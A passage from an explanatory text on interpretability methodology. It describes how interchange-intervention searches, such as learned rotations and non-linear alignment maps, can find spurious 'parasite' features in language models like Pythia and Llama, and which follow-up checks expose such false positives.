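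Swapping a direction can change the output more than swapping the whole layer even when the direction is not a false positive. In the 20° conjunction network, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping the first input's rotated coordinate $y_1$ raises the output by 1.28, while swapping the whole layer raises it by 0.68. The whole-layer swap has a smaller effect because it also carries over the second input's change from 1 to 0, which lowers the output by 0.60. The whole layer is therefore a fair standard only if the base and source differ in just the variable under test, as they did in the GPT-2 experiment.

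### Maps that can match any algorithm

In these examples the search could choose only directions or subspaces. The risk is greater with non-linear alignment maps, which can bend and stretch the layer as well as turn it. Sutter and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that an unrestricted invertible map can match a network to any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
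- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A search can find a concept the network does not use if its map acts as a lookup table. Suppose the map converts each state into two new coordinates, one for the variable and one for everything else, and each coordinate by itself identifies the input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the other identifies the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any state, including one that leads the network to output the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then only outputs an answer that the map has already computed.

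The last assumption is necessary because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, whatever the map, so the network's ordinary answer must already agree with the algorithm's. The theorem therefore doesn't cover untrained networks, but experiments show that they can come very close to matching the algorithm under swaps.

Sutter and colleagues looked for a variable that records the order of names in sentences like those about Mary and John. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. Swapping an input with itself would expose this failure, but such swaps are rare among random pairs.

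With a linear map, IIA in the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only at the end. A non-linear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. On the equality task, the most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks.

The non-linear maps worked on sentences outside their training data, so they had not just memorized individual examples. But in an experiment with entirely new names, IIA was low. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will generalize. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard generalization as essential, but they offer no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in IIA justifies.

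### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an English language model that can match a verb to a singular or plural subject, then imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's answers stay exactly the same. Yet a linear map can connect the neuron to the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping "woman" for "man" seems to turn "is" into "are".

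They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike in the three-neuron example, the network may use both directions for other purposes. Under any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(b) + \big(r\cdot(h(s)-h(b))\big)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1.$$

The swap measures the difference between source and base along $r$ and adds it along $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction. In a general linear map they can differ, so the swap can measure gender along one direction and change the verb along another. It can also amplify the difference.

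Suppose the state has two coordinates, $(g, n)$. Gender $g$ is −1 or 1, and the model chooses a plural verb if $n$ is positive. The base is $(-1, -3)$ and the source is $(1, -3)$, so both sentences have singular subjects. Swapping along the 45° direction gives $(0, -2)$, and the verb stays singular. No other rotation can make it plural, because none raises $n$ by more than 1. But a swap that reads along $r = (1, 0)$ and writes along $w = (1, 2)$ gives $(1, 1)$, and the verb becomes plural. If gender were −4 or 4 instead, swapping along the 45° direction would give $(0, 1)$, which is also plural.

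The paper's theorem gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can make the network appear to implement an algorithm that connects two directions. One direction must separate two groups of inputs by a clear margin. Moving far enough along the other must change the output. Inputs within a group must also be similar enough that swapping between them doesn't accidentally change the answer. A second theorem covers rotations, which need a larger gap between the groups because they can't amplify it.

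The proof also requires the network's ordinary answers to follow the algorithm, a condition the theorem doesn't list. If they didn't, swapping an input with itself would expose the mismatch. The gender example violates this condition, because an English model doesn't continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". In the experiment on this example, the researchers therefore asked for no change when base and source had the same gender.

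They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. It consisted of a rotation and a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1b, swapping gender with this map clearly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. A plain rotation had a weaker effect. In GPT-2 medium, the two maps did about equally well. In the best layer, either map made the requested verb form about twelve times more probable relative to the other form. Restricting a search to rotations therefore doesn't reliably prevent it from finding a nonsensical feature.

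### The carried one

Nobody would propose that gender controls a verb's number, so this result does no harm. A carried digit in addition is a more plausible variable. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. If a swap removes the carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such problems, but rotations failed to isolate the carry, as they had in the MIB benchmark. Sutter, Yao and colleagues isolated it with the slightly richer map. Without further tests, one might have concluded that the model stores the carry linearly and that rotations were too rigid to isolate it.

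They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a different amount, from 1 to 9. With 7, for example, removing the carry should turn 91 into 84, though no sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7. For every amount, the swap gave the requested answer in at least 96.6% of cases. This doesn't prove that the alignment with 10 is false, but a high score is no evidence for it, because the same search also succeeds with nonsensical amounts.

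Further evidence comes from removing the two-dimensional subspace that the richer map had singled out, which lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. Losing the carry altogether should have lowered accuracy much more, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits require a carry. By contrast, the same model lost most of its ability to add when Feucht and colleagues disabled its 28 addition neurons.

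Sutter, Yao and colleagues also moved the state through the plane of these two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. This suggests only that the model probably doesn't represent the carry in this subspace. It may still do so in some other way, perhaps non-linearly. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs.

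### States that no input produces

In the three-neuron network, swapping the diagonal direction produces the state (3, 2, 1). On ordinary inputs, the first and third neurons are always equal and the second is always zero, so the network never reaches this state by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are common and that a test on neurons produces them too.

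Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 in the plane of two neurons. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for nearly every shape, swapping neuron values between ordinary states eventually produces a state outside the set. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes, which doesn't cover the 20° network because its states form a tilted square.

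They also compared ordinary states with states produced by interventions for three methods, including Boundless DAS and sparse autoencoders. For each method, the states after intervention differed from ordinary states more than sets of ordinary states differ from one another.

A swap that puts the network in an unusual state can be harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of the value along a direction, a value of 5 instead of the usual 1 doesn't change the answer. Changes in directions that later layers ignore are harmless too. The swap is harmful when the unusual state activates a pathway that is idle in ordinary runs. It may then produce the predicted answer through that pathway, or change behaviour on inputs the experimenter didn't test.

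Whether a difference is harmful also depends on the claim. Unusual states are less of a problem for an experimenter who claims only that a swap controls the answer than for one who claims to have found the usual route to it. Grant and colleagues reduced the differences by adding a term to the training objective that keeps swapped states close to ordinary ones. In the Alpaca experiment, the interventions remained as accurate as before. But a parasite feature can also lead to a state that the model reaches in ordinary runs from other inputs, and keeping states realistic wouldn't expose it.

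### What to check after a successful search

Testing the map on new swaps exposes memorization, especially if the new inputs contain new words. The non-linear maps for Pythia failed the test with new words. But a false positive can still generalize, as the diagonal direction does in the three-neuron network. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map that made the topic of a short review, entertainment or food, control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. On reviews with entirely new nouns and adjectives, the swap still made the requested judgment 37 times more probable relative to the other.

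An untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself. If the copy scores nearly as high as the trained network, the result is weak evidence about what the network learned. A low score on the copy is less conclusive, because a parasite may need directions that only training creates. For example, a direction that controls verbs requires a network that has learned some grammar. Searching the trained network for a nonsensical variable, such as a carry worth 7, helps test for parasites of this kind.

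Swapping the whole layer exposes directions whose effect the layer doesn't normally have. Swapping every position's state in a layer from a sentence about a woman into one about a man makes the model continue with "is", as it would for the woman, so a direction that produces "are" is suspect. The check doesn't help if the real variable is also in the layer, as in the three-neuron network, where swapping the whole layer and swapping the diagonal direction both give 5. It can't expose the parasitic carry either. The problems $27+64$ and $20+61$ have the same sum of tens digits and the same final digit in the answer, and differ only in the carry. Swapping either the whole layer or the parasite from the second problem into the first should give 81.

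Removing the subspace tests whether the network relies on it, but the result depends on what is removed. In the three-neuron network, setting the diagonal direction to zero turns the state $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output falls from $x$ to 0. The direction looks essential because removing it activates the dormant second neuron. Removing the whole plane of the first two neurons leaves the output at $x$. A better test therefore removes both the direction that separates the inputs and the one that steers the output, as in the carry experiment. Even then, other parts of the network may compensate for the loss, so unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the network never used the subspace.

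Finally, researchers can try the simplest maps first and use a more complex one only if it improves the result on new inputs. This limits how much the map can compute by itself. However, a simple map can still be wrong. The diagonal direction needs only a 45° rotation, and a network may actually encode a concept non-linearly.

The neuron-aligned restriction is the strictest version of this precaution, and it prevents some false positives. When an experimenter swaps a set of neurons, each neuron takes either its base value or its source value. The second neuron in the three-neuron network is zero on both the base and source inputs, so it stays zero, and no set of neurons can reproduce the third neuron's effect. The diagonal direction and the parasite features both rely on turning a difference in one neuron into activity in another, which swapping whole neurons can't do.

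This protection works only if the neurons' axes are meaningful. If someone built the three-neuron network in the rotated coordinates, the diagonal direction would be a neuron, and the test would select it. The restriction to neurons also doesn't ensure a unique explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect neuron-aligned explanations in tiny networks. It would also reject the correct high-level model of the 20° network. The restriction is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a requirement. If neurons do as well as learned directions on new inputs, there is little reason to accept the extra freedom of a rotation. If the learned directions do better, the experimenter has to show that the improvement comes from the network and not from the search.
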